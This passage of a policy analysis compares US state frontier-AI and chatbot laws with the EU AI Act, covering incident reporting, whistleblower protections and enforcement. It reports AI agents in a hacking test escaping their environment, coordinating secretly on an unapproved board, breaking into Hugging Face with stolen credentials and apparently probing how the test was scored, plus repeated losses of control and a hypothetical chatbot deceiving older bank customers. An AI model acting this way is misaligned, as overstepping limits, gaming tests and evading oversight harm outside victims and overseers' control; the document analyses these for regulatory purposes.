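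Washington and Oregon followed in March 2026 with laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), these laws go further than California's by also addressing how companies design chatbots to keep people talking. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) found that 11 states had passed laws on consumer-facing chatbots by June. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts 12 states but names the same 11.

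The duty to respond to a crisis has no minimum number of victims and applies as soon as one user expresses suicidal thoughts, whether or not anyone is hurt. Legislators could omit a minimum because they were addressing one kind of harm and knew of a precaution that companies could take in every case. California's law also lets injured users sue, and from July 2027 companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

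These laws are a fair example of Scott Wiener's principle of one bill for each problem, and a more successful one than the bills on automated decisions. But they cover only part of Example B. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) quotes Washington's definition, which starts with any AI system with a "natural language interface" and resembles California's. California's definition also depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. A general assistant such as ChatGPT may qualify, but its owner can dispute that. A crisis hotline also would not have helped the woman with epilepsy, who was asking about her medicine.

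The laws also came after the deaths that prompted them. Covering different harms in separate bills works well once legislators know what the harms are, but it doesn't help them discover new ones.

### Why limit the law to one incident?

Causation is easier to establish for one large event than for many separate harms. Mowshowitz wrote that under SB 1047 a model's contribution had to be "counterfactually important to the outcome", meaning roughly that the harm would probably not have happened without it. SB 53 also requires showing that the model contributed to the harm. Investigators of a chemical attack can answer that question once for all the victims, but investigators of 60 suicides must answer it separately for each person, because their histories, illnesses and families differ.

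Adding up every harm would also remove the certainty that supporters value in a narrow law. Developers can't easily predict whether small losses across all uses of a model will add up to more than a billion dollars. With 800 million users, an average loss of $1.25 each would total $1 billion. A threshold based on total harm would therefore cover almost any fault in a popular product, and whether a company crossed it would depend at least as much on how many users it had as on how dangerous its model was.

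The worry about a law that covers everything is that a safety framework would have to deal with billing errors, bad tax advice and unhappy customers as well as pandemics, and the people writing it might spend most of their time on the most common problems. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the bill's backers reassured readers that it "only addresses extreme risks".

These are good reasons to limit the law, but the conduct list already provides most of the limit. If legislators deleted only the words "arising from a single incident", the billing fault and the 60 deaths would still fall outside the law. The change would mainly add cases like the automated fraud and the nerve agent attacks in two cities, which few people would call everyday harm.

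The argument about certainty is also weaker for these cases. A developer that wants to know whether its agent can defraud people without supervision can run the same evaluation whether or not the law adds the victims together. Causation isn't much harder to prove either, since one agent's records could connect it to all 400,000 thefts. The single-incident test protects developers from having to add up unrelated crimes by thousands of different users. Legislators could have given them the same protection by keeping the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have counted the thefts in one campaign together but left out unrelated thefts by other users.

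### Other ways of counting

A law could add up all deaths, injuries and losses from the same model and the same kind of listed conduct over a fixed period, such as 12 months. That would cover the fraud and the two nerve agent attacks. But any fixed period would miss some slower harm. If the same $1.2 billion fraud ran at a steady pace for 18 months, it would take only $800 million in any 12 months and stay under the threshold. The definition in the World Trade Center case avoided this problem by joining losses with similar causes regardless of time, but if a law used that definition, lawyers would argue about which causes are similar.

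To cover the 60 deaths, legislators would also have to add something like encouraging self-harm to the conduct list and say who decides whether a chatbot contributed to a death, because a coroner, a court and the developer might all reach different answers.

Severity tiers would replace the single threshold with several. One death with credible evidence of a link to a chatbot might require a report to the state. Ten deaths linked to the same fault in a year might require an investigation and a plan to fix it, and more than 50 might bring in the full duties of a frontier law. These numbers are illustrative, but SB 53 already contains the idea. Under the act, a loss of control that kills one person is a reportable event, and developers' frameworks may use "multiple-tiered thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. Tiers make it less important exactly where the top threshold sits, because a company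 whose chatbot was linked to 49 deaths would already have had to act. They would also create more paperwork and more disputes over weak evidence in the lowest tier.

Rates per user deal better with scale. A regulator could compare OpenAI's 0.15 percent with other companies' rates or follow it from one model to the next. But a company can't control how many people come to it in distress, so the share of those people to whom its model responds badly would be more useful. Suppose that share was 1 percent, or 12,000 of the 1.2 million people a week. An improvement of 65 to 80 percent, like the one OpenAI reported, would cut the number to between 2,400 and 4,200. A regulator could see that progress, or a sudden reversal after an update, without proving what caused any single death.

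A low rate of harm can still produce a large total. If a chatbot with 800 million users seriously harms one in 10 million each week, that is 80 people a week. A start-up with 100,000 users and a rate a hundred times higher harms one person a week. A law based only on rates would target the start-up, while a law based only on totals would target the big company even though its product is much safer. Regulators would need both numbers and an agreed definition of a bad response, since a company that writes its own definition can improve its rate by changing the definition.

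## What companies must report and which employees are protected

A regulator can count harm in any of these ways only if someone reports it. The frontier laws require developers to report certain incidents to the state, and California and Illinois also protect some employees who raise warnings. Developers must report incidents at a much lower level of harm than the definition of catastrophic risk suggests.

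### Four kinds of critical safety incident

All three states define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces. The definition covers four kinds of event:

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them | One death or bodily injury |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | One death or bodily injury |
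| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm, probably above the 50-person or billion-dollar threshold |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the behavior must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk |

If a model escaped its developer's control and shut down equipment in a hospital, injuring one patient, the developer would have to report the incident. The injury wouldn't need to be serious, because the definition requires only "bodily injury".

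But the lower threshold doesn't cover everyday harms such as a chatbot's bad medical advice, which involves neither theft of model weights nor a loss of control in the ordinary sense.

The injury requirement also leaves out some events that the laws' supporters fear. If criminals stole the weights of a model that could help them make a pathogen, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident. The developer would have to report it only after someone was hurt, and by then the thieves might have had the model for months.

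It's less clear how the statutes apply to an attack that falls short of a catastrophe. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's help to make a nerve agent that could have killed thousands but kills 12. The developer could argue that no catastrophic risk materialized, because 12 deaths is below the threshold. The attorney general could answer that the risk was catastrophic and that the 12 deaths resulted from it. The statutes support either reading. The attack wouldn't count as a loss of control, because a human was directing the model.

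A developer must report deception by its model even if nobody is hurt, unless it occurs during a test designed to provoke it. The statutes don't define a "materially increased" risk, so the developer is the first to judge whether a risk meets that standard.

### Deadlines and recipients

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
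| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| First yearly summary due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The laws also differ in when the reporting period starts. A developer in California might spend weeks investigating whether a loss of control had caused an injury, then argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended. That argument is harder to make in New York and Illinois, where a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the period. Morrison Foerster advises developers to build a detection and reporting process that can meet the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines.

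The 24-hour rule applies only when an event meets the definition of a critical safety incident and poses an imminent danger. If a model has escaped and is attacking a hospital's network, the event may not qualify until someone is injured, unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the definition requires.

A developer's report must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, and describe it in a "short and plain statement". The states' reporting forms will also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can file reports too, but officials don't have to review them.

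### What the public will learn

Incident reports are exempt from public records requests in all three states. California's officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. The California legislature justified the exemption by finding that releasing information in the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unpatched security flaw, but a weaker reason to withhold the company's name years later.

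California will publish two yearly summaries, one of incidents and another, from the attorney general, of employees' warnings. Each will combine the reports and leave out identifying details. An earlier version of the bill would have had the attorney general report on both incidents and warnings, according to a California State Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis.

It will be hard to keep companies anonymous when a law covers only a handful of them. If the summary mentions an agent that broke into another company's servers, readers will know which developer was involved. Officials may respond by publishing little more than a count of incidents.

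New York has more flexibility to change its reporting rules. The New York State Senate's final text lets the new office consider additional reporting and publication requirements, including for information after an incident, so the office could ask for more without waiting for the legislature. However, a developer might challenge a rule that went far beyond catastrophic risk.

### How SB 53 protects employees

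SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models for bioweapons knowledge clearly qualifies, and someone who guards the weights against theft probably does too. A salesperson or a designer of shopping tools normally doesn't.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger" or that the developer has violated the act. She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong or the danger she reports breaks no law.

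A covered employee can take the information to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The act doesn't protect her for going to a journalist. It doesn't list the Office of Emergency Services either, even though that office receives the company's incident reports.

A developer may not punish a covered employee for a protected disclosure or use a contract, such as a confidentiality agreement, to prevent one. It must also tell covered employees about these rights, either with a permanent notice at work or in writing each year.

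Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, which employees need only a good-faith belief to use. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the disclosures every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. Employees may still be identifiable in practice, since only a few people may know about a particular test result.

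If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She must first show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. For example, a company that fires her a week after she contacts the attorney general would need more than a plausible story about poor performance. She can also ask for a quick order reinstating her, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten colleagues into silence. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

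### Who is left out in California

Contractors are not covered employees, although AI companies often use outside testers. Most staff are not covered either, regardless of how much they know. A safety researcher who reports a danger that is not catastrophic does not get the special protection unless the company has also violated the act.

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, fills part of this gap. It protects any employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about something she reasonably believes violates a law or regulation. SB 53 leaves that protection in place and confirms that employees outside the safety team can use it to report violations of the act.

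SB 53 made the general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, more useful. A large developer that breaks its own safety framework now violates a statute, so an accountant who reports the breach has protection that she might not have had in 2025. But neither law protects an employee who warns that a lawful product is hurting people one at a time.

### New York and Illinois

New York's final act contains no employee protections, so workers must rely on the state's general labor law. Section 740 of that law protects employees, former employees and some independent contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about a violation of law, or about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to be catastrophic or illegal. New York workers lack SB 53's anonymous channel and yearly notice, but some of them can report a wider range of dangers than their counterparts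 in California.

Illinois combines the two approaches. The Illinois General Assembly copied California's anonymous channel, notice and definition of a covered employee, and added the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients. It left out California's rule on the burden of proof.

The legislature also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act, which protects any employee who reports a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The amendment forbids retaliation against anyone who discloses a violation of the frontier law in good faith. Unlike the general protections, it does not specify who must receive the information, so a lawyer could argue that it protects an employee who goes to a newspaper.

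The Illinois text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the employee protections are in Section 20. Legislators should correct this, because a worker may hesitate to send the state a warning that others could obtain.

### An engineer and her older customers

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works for a large frontier developer that runs a bank's customer service chatbot. She discovers that the chatbot tells older customers their free accounts have closed and moves them to accounts that cost $15 a month. If this happens to 100,000 people, they lose a total of $18 million a year.

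The company doesn't have to report this as a critical safety incident. Nobody has been physically injured, the loss is far below $1 billion, and the model is deceiving customers rather than its developer.

SB 53 doesn't protect the engineer either. She builds customer service tools, so she probably isn't a covered employee. The act wouldn't protect even a colleague on the safety team, because the danger isn't catastrophic and the company hasn't violated the act.

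Section 1102.5 probably protects both employees. Misleading customers about fees can violate state consumer law, and either employee could take that concern to the attorney general or a manager. But if the engineer were a contractor, or went to a reporter first, she would probably not be protected.

She would have less protection if the chatbot caused harm without breaking any law, for example by giving older patients confusing advice about their medicines. New York's and Illinois's general laws would probably protect an employee who reported a specific danger to patients' health. California's would not, even though the state passed the first frontier law.

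### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the agents to hack as part of a cybersecurity test, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

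METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in an August investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

Only California's law was in force. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had disclosed the attack voluntarily.

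Snow's conclusion is easy to accept for most of the definition of catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision and evaded their developer's control, and the definition lists both kinds of conduct. But nobody was reported hurt, and nothing suggests a billion dollars in damage.

It is harder to tell whether the deception provision applies. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion for tests may not apply. The agents' secret coordination might count as a deceptive technique, and their success against a real company might demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. But an agent can escape through a software flaw without deceiving anyone. SB 53 doesn't clearly require a report, though a cautious developer would have filed one.

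SB 53's reporting duty mostly depends on harm that has happened, but its protection for employees who warn the state depends on a reasonable belief about danger. A safety researcher at OpenAI could reasonably have thought that hundreds of agents able to escape and hack together might one day cause a billion dollars of damage. SB 53 would then have protected her if she had told the attorney general about the incident, even though the company didn't have to report it.

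But if she had called Hugging Face to warn it that OpenAI's agents were inside its servers, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 would clearly have protected her. Both are written for disclosures to officials or within the company, not to the victim of an attack.

### What California's lawsuit relies on

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It doesn't cite SB 53, although the unfair competition law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes.

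Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight while it tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. He also alleges that it missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. He claims that such testing is a nuisance because it endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. He wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, that the suit singles OpenAI out, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

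Neither of these older laws has SB 53's threshold of 50 victims, though a public nuisance must by definition affect a considerable number of people, even if unequally. Penalties can also be larger, because the unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, and 400 violations would equal SB 53's $1 million maximum for one. A court may still decide that risky software testing isn't a nuisance, since judges developed that idea for things like polluted water and blocked roads.

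The lawsuit also shows how little the state learned through SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about and has answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. If SB 53 had required reports of these events, his office could have started with those reports instead of demanding the information.

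### Filings and enforcement so far

California has been able to receive incident reports since January 2026, but no official count appears to be public yet. The first yearly summaries are due in January 2027. Companies must also regularly submit summaries of risk from internal use, according to the web page of Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Those summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them mentioned escaping agents before July.

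The state doesn't seem to have sought a penalty under SB 53 either. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have violated the act with its latest releases. The group told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*) that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. If so, OpenAI may have broken its own framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty for that without showing that anyone was harmed.

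Officials have mostly used general powers instead. California Attorney General Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Around the same time, news reports described a widening Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of states that asked the company for information. California also had to ask for information, even though it has a frontier law and Pennsylvania does not.

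### Proposals for wider reporting

The Hugging Face attack persuaded several people who had shaped or been subject to SB 53 that its reporting rules were too narrow. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Scott Wiener argued that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. He has a point about reporting, because SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. These included cases where a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested.

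Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI also wants the law changed, to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The company would define these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack without requiring a minimum number of victims or dollar amount of damage. It might not cover agents that took over OpenAI's own computers, which Bonta says also happened, or agents that shut down a hospital's network without exposing any data.

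The monitoring duty matters as much as the definition. If developers must report only what they discover, they have an incentive to look less carefully so that they have less to report. Requiring them to look reduces that incentive, though the state would still need a way to check how well they did it.

With wider reporting, officials could miss an important warning among hundreds of trivial ones, and a leak could reveal security flaws before anyone had fixed them. But the number of reports looks manageable. If eight developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, the state would receive 640 reports, or about 12 a week. It could ask for brief quarterly notices of minor escapes and keep the short deadlines for reporting attacks on outsiders. *Trust but Verify* also concludes that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

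Congress could address the gaps in employee protection separately. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover independent contractors as well as employees in every state. It would protect them when they report violations of federal law involving AI, or failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security. The San Francisco engineer, or a contractor doing the same work, might qualify because deceiving customers can violate federal consumer law.

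The federal bill would protect people who choose to speak, but it wouldn't require companies to report incidents. OpenAI's amendment would require more reports, but only about security breaches. Even if legislators passed both, the bank chatbot's developer would have no duty to tell the state that it had misled 100,000 customers.

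## What the EU AI Act shows about covering both kinds of harm

The European Union's AI Act covers catastrophes and everyday harms in one law. It entered into force on August 1, 2024, and has been taking effect in stages. One set of rules depends on what people use an AI system for, such as choosing job applicants. Another applies to companies that develop general-purpose models, with extra duties for those developing the most capable ones. Critics of the American frontier laws want a similar combination, so Europe's experience is some evidence of whether it can work.

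### Rules for uses

The Act bans some uses of AI outright. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways, or score them unfairly in ways that threaten their rights.

The EU AI Act permits high-risk AI systems but regulates them heavily. Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* lists eight areas, including hiring, managing workers, credit scoring, exams, public benefits, policing, border control and the courts. A second group is AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Neither group depends on training computation or the number of victims. Colorado's 2024 act worked in much the same way.

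Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess its risks, check its data for bias, document how it works and design it so people can oversee it. Deployers, such as employers and banks, have fewer duties.

### Rules for the most capable models

The European Commission's *Article 3* sets out separate definitions for the model rules. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many different products. It falls into the top category, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

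The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and there is no revenue test, so the European rules cover many more models.

The Commission can also place a model that falls below the threshold in the top category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in that category. For example, it could designate Kimi K2.5, which falls below both the European and American thresholds. No official in California, New York or Illinois has that power. The Commission must also revise the threshold when technical progress outdates it, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to legislators. Both powers would address Newsom's 2024 complaint about small but dangerous models.

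Under the EU AI Act, a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions. It must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". And the harm must be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the model.

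This definition contains no death toll, dollar figure or single-incident test. A small harm to each of millions of people could qualify because it affects so many. Fundamental rights include the right not to suffer discrimination, so discrimination by a biased model might seem to qualify too.

The condition about high-impact capabilities is the obstacle to treating ordinary hiring bias as a systemic risk. The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues showed that small models can be at least as biased as large ones, so such bias is hard to call specific to the most advanced models. A critic could answer that employers let capable models make decisions they would never trust to weak ones. This argument is reasonable, but the Commission would have to accept it before developers had to treat ordinary hiring bias as a systemic risk.

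### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act requires developers in the top category to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models from theft and attack. A Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains one way to carry out these broad duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must comply with the Act in some other way.

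Independent experts led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories must identify risks in two ways, one of which is to always assess four named risks. Georgetown University's CSET lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation.

The first three closely match the kinds of conduct in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The main addition is harmful manipulation, which concerns models that could distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers, for example through personalized propaganda before an election. Such manipulation could do great damage without killing anyone or destroying property, so the American laws leave it out.

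Signatories must also draw up a wider list of possible risks. The Code's examples include major accidents and risks to public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, economic security, democratic processes, and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. But signatories then remove any risk that does not fit the legal definition. A company could list discrimination, for example, then remove it after concluding that the problem is not specific to the most advanced models.

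This is still more than SB 53 requires. The company has to consider discrimination, and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, can question its reasoning. But most of the detailed work concerns the four named risks. For each, the company must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and describe the safeguards each level would require.

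The experts who led the drafting wanted the Commission to go further in this direction. In a statement published with the chapter, they urged the Commission to say that the duties applied only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had assumed that the duties would cover about 5 to 15 companies, not many more than SB 53 does, but they worried that the 10^25 threshold would soon cover hundreds of models.

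The Code is much stricter than the American laws in what it requires after an assessment. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess, and if necessary withhold or withdraw the model. Before release it must also send the AI Office a report justifying its decision. Each signatory sets its own standard of acceptable risk, so one with a lax standard could still approve a dangerous model, but it would have to defend that standard to a regulator.

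### Reporting a single death

The rules on incidents reach much further into everyday harm than the rules on risk assessment. A serious incident under the Act can be a single death, serious harm to one person's health, or serious harm to property or the environment. It can also be a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The Code sets these deadlines for a first report:

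| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline after the company learns of that involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

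A company must report an incident if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model contributed, even indirectly. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

No American frontier law would require a report in the earlier example of 60 suicides after conversations with one chatbot. Under the Code, the developer would have to report the first death within 10 days of learning that its model had probably played a part. The AI Office could then notice a pattern after a few deaths.

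The developer still decides whether a link is reasonably likely, and a company facing lawsuits over suicides has a reason to doubt it. The Code tries to reduce companies' worry about liability by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also tells signatories to look for incidents in police reports, news stories and social media, which makes it harder to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

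Discrimination is more difficult. Draft Commission guidance on incidents involving high-risk systems, described by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), would make a breach of fundamental rights reportable only if it interfered with those rights significantly and on a large scale. The Commission wanted to avoid receiving too many reports. One unfair rejection would therefore not be enough, though thousands might be. European officials, too, saw a need for some threshold of scale, but they did not set a number or require the harm to come from a single incident.

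The developer of the chatbot that misled 100,000 older bank customers might have to report the incident as serious harm to property or large-scale age discrimination, but neither description clearly fits.

### The biased hiring model in Europe

Suppose a software vendor builds a résumé-ranking tool on a frontier model, a retailer in Lyon uses it, and the tool marks down Black applicants.

This tool is plainly high-risk. In its examples for employers and vendors, the European Commission describes a similar tool that ranks candidates for recruiters. It counts as high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because they rely mainly on its rankings. The Commission warns that such a tool could exclude women or disabled people. By contrast, software that only schedules interviews is exempt.

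Once the high-risk rules apply, the duties will divide roughly like this:

| Company | Main duties | Owed to |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Explain the model's abilities and limits | The vendor |
| Frontier developer | Assess and reduce systemic risks | The AI Office |
| Vendor | Look for bias and correct it, keep records, report serious incidents | National authority |
| Vendor | Provide instructions and a way for people to oversee the tool | The retailer |
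| Retailer | Follow the instructions and have a competent person oversee the tool | National authority |
| Retailer | Tell applicants about the tool and, on request, explain its role in a decision | Applicants |

The main duty to look for bias therefore falls on the vendor, whose position resembles Workday's in the American lawsuit. The frontier developer would probably have no duty to test its general model for hiring bias. If it sold a hiring tool itself, it would have the vendor's duties, and the AI Office, rather than a national authority, would supervise it.

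If a manager pasted résumés into a general chatbot, the retailer could legally become the provider and take on the vendor's duties, because it would be using a general system for a high-risk purpose. Few managers are likely to know this, and a regulator would have trouble finding out that it had happened.

The rejected applicant can't claim damages under the Act itself, but she can complain to a regulator. She can also sue the retailer under discrimination law. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the retailer must prove that it didn't discriminate. Being told that software ranked her and what role it played would help her find those facts.

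But she won't get most of this help until December 2, 2027, when the high-risk rules for hiring start. Even then, vendors may keep selling a type of system that was on the market before that date, without meeting the new requirements, until they significantly change its design. It isn't clear whether replacing the underlying language model would count as such a change. If it didn't, a vendor could avoid the rules for years while its product became quite different.

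### Why the high-risk rules are late

The rules on hiring, credit and policing were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the final text appeared on July 24, 2026, and took effect three days later, six days before the old deadline. According to the Council statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, legislators had treated the delay with "utmost priority" because the deadline was close.

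| Part of the Act | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from December 2, 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties by the AI Office | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
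| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay. One is that technical standards were late. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and providers to deal with bias, but leaves much of the detail to standards bodies. Without standards, a vendor has to guess how much testing is enough.

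The other reason is that national governments were slow to set up their regulators. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for enforcement. The deadline was August 2025.

Along with concessions to industry, the amendments added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans took effect on December 2, 2026. They can cover apps built for the purpose, as well as a general image generator whose provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Such images are an everyday harm, usually to one victim at a time, and legislators acted on it in the same text that postponed the hiring rules.

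The omnibus also made bias testing easier. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as race, which a company may need in order to check whether its system treats groups differently. The Act already made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. Legislators extended this exception to employers and to the developers of other systems and models, when the data are strictly necessary. A frontier developer can therefore use such data to test for bias, but still has no clear duty to do so.

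### Enforcement against model developers

The model rules stayed closer to schedule. The Code came out about ten weeks after its legal deadline, but developers' duties began on time in August 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI agreed only to the safety chapter.

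The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict access to the European market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $300 million, while the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

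On August 24 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Mätzler says those with models in the top category received extra questions about their systemic-risk duties.

The first serious dispute concerns the Hugging Face attack, which also exposed the limits of SB 53. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organizations. The investigation also covers an Anthropic model that gained access to three other organizations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

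A break-in of this kind looks like a "serious cybersecurity breach", which signatories must report within five days even if nobody is hurt, with no minimum loss. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers told reporters that this exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach.

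The AI Office can argue that the exemption should be weaker if a company was testing a model it already sold. It can also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, in which they recognized that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, so a court may have to decide.

SB 53 plainly covers a developer's internal work, but state officials concluded that the Hugging Face attack did too little harm to require a report. The EU's rules, by contrast, cover the harm but may not cover the model. Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the attack from a company's blog post.

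The AI Office may also be understaffed. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that it has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The experts who led work on the Code's safety chapter recommended 100 people for that unit and 200 for implementing the whole Act. The AI Office doesn't seem to have announced any fines against model developers yet, which is unsurprising after only four months.

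### What each American side can take from it

Critics of the narrow state laws can point out that the EU covers both kinds of harm in one law without making its catastrophe rules unworkable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state's. Several leading American developers signed the Code anyway.

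OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already committed to tracking deaths and serious injuries linked to their models and reporting them to the AI Office. If California asked for similar reports, the companies could reuse much of that work, which is a strong argument for broader incident reports. The state would have to define what counts as a link, but it could start with the European wording.

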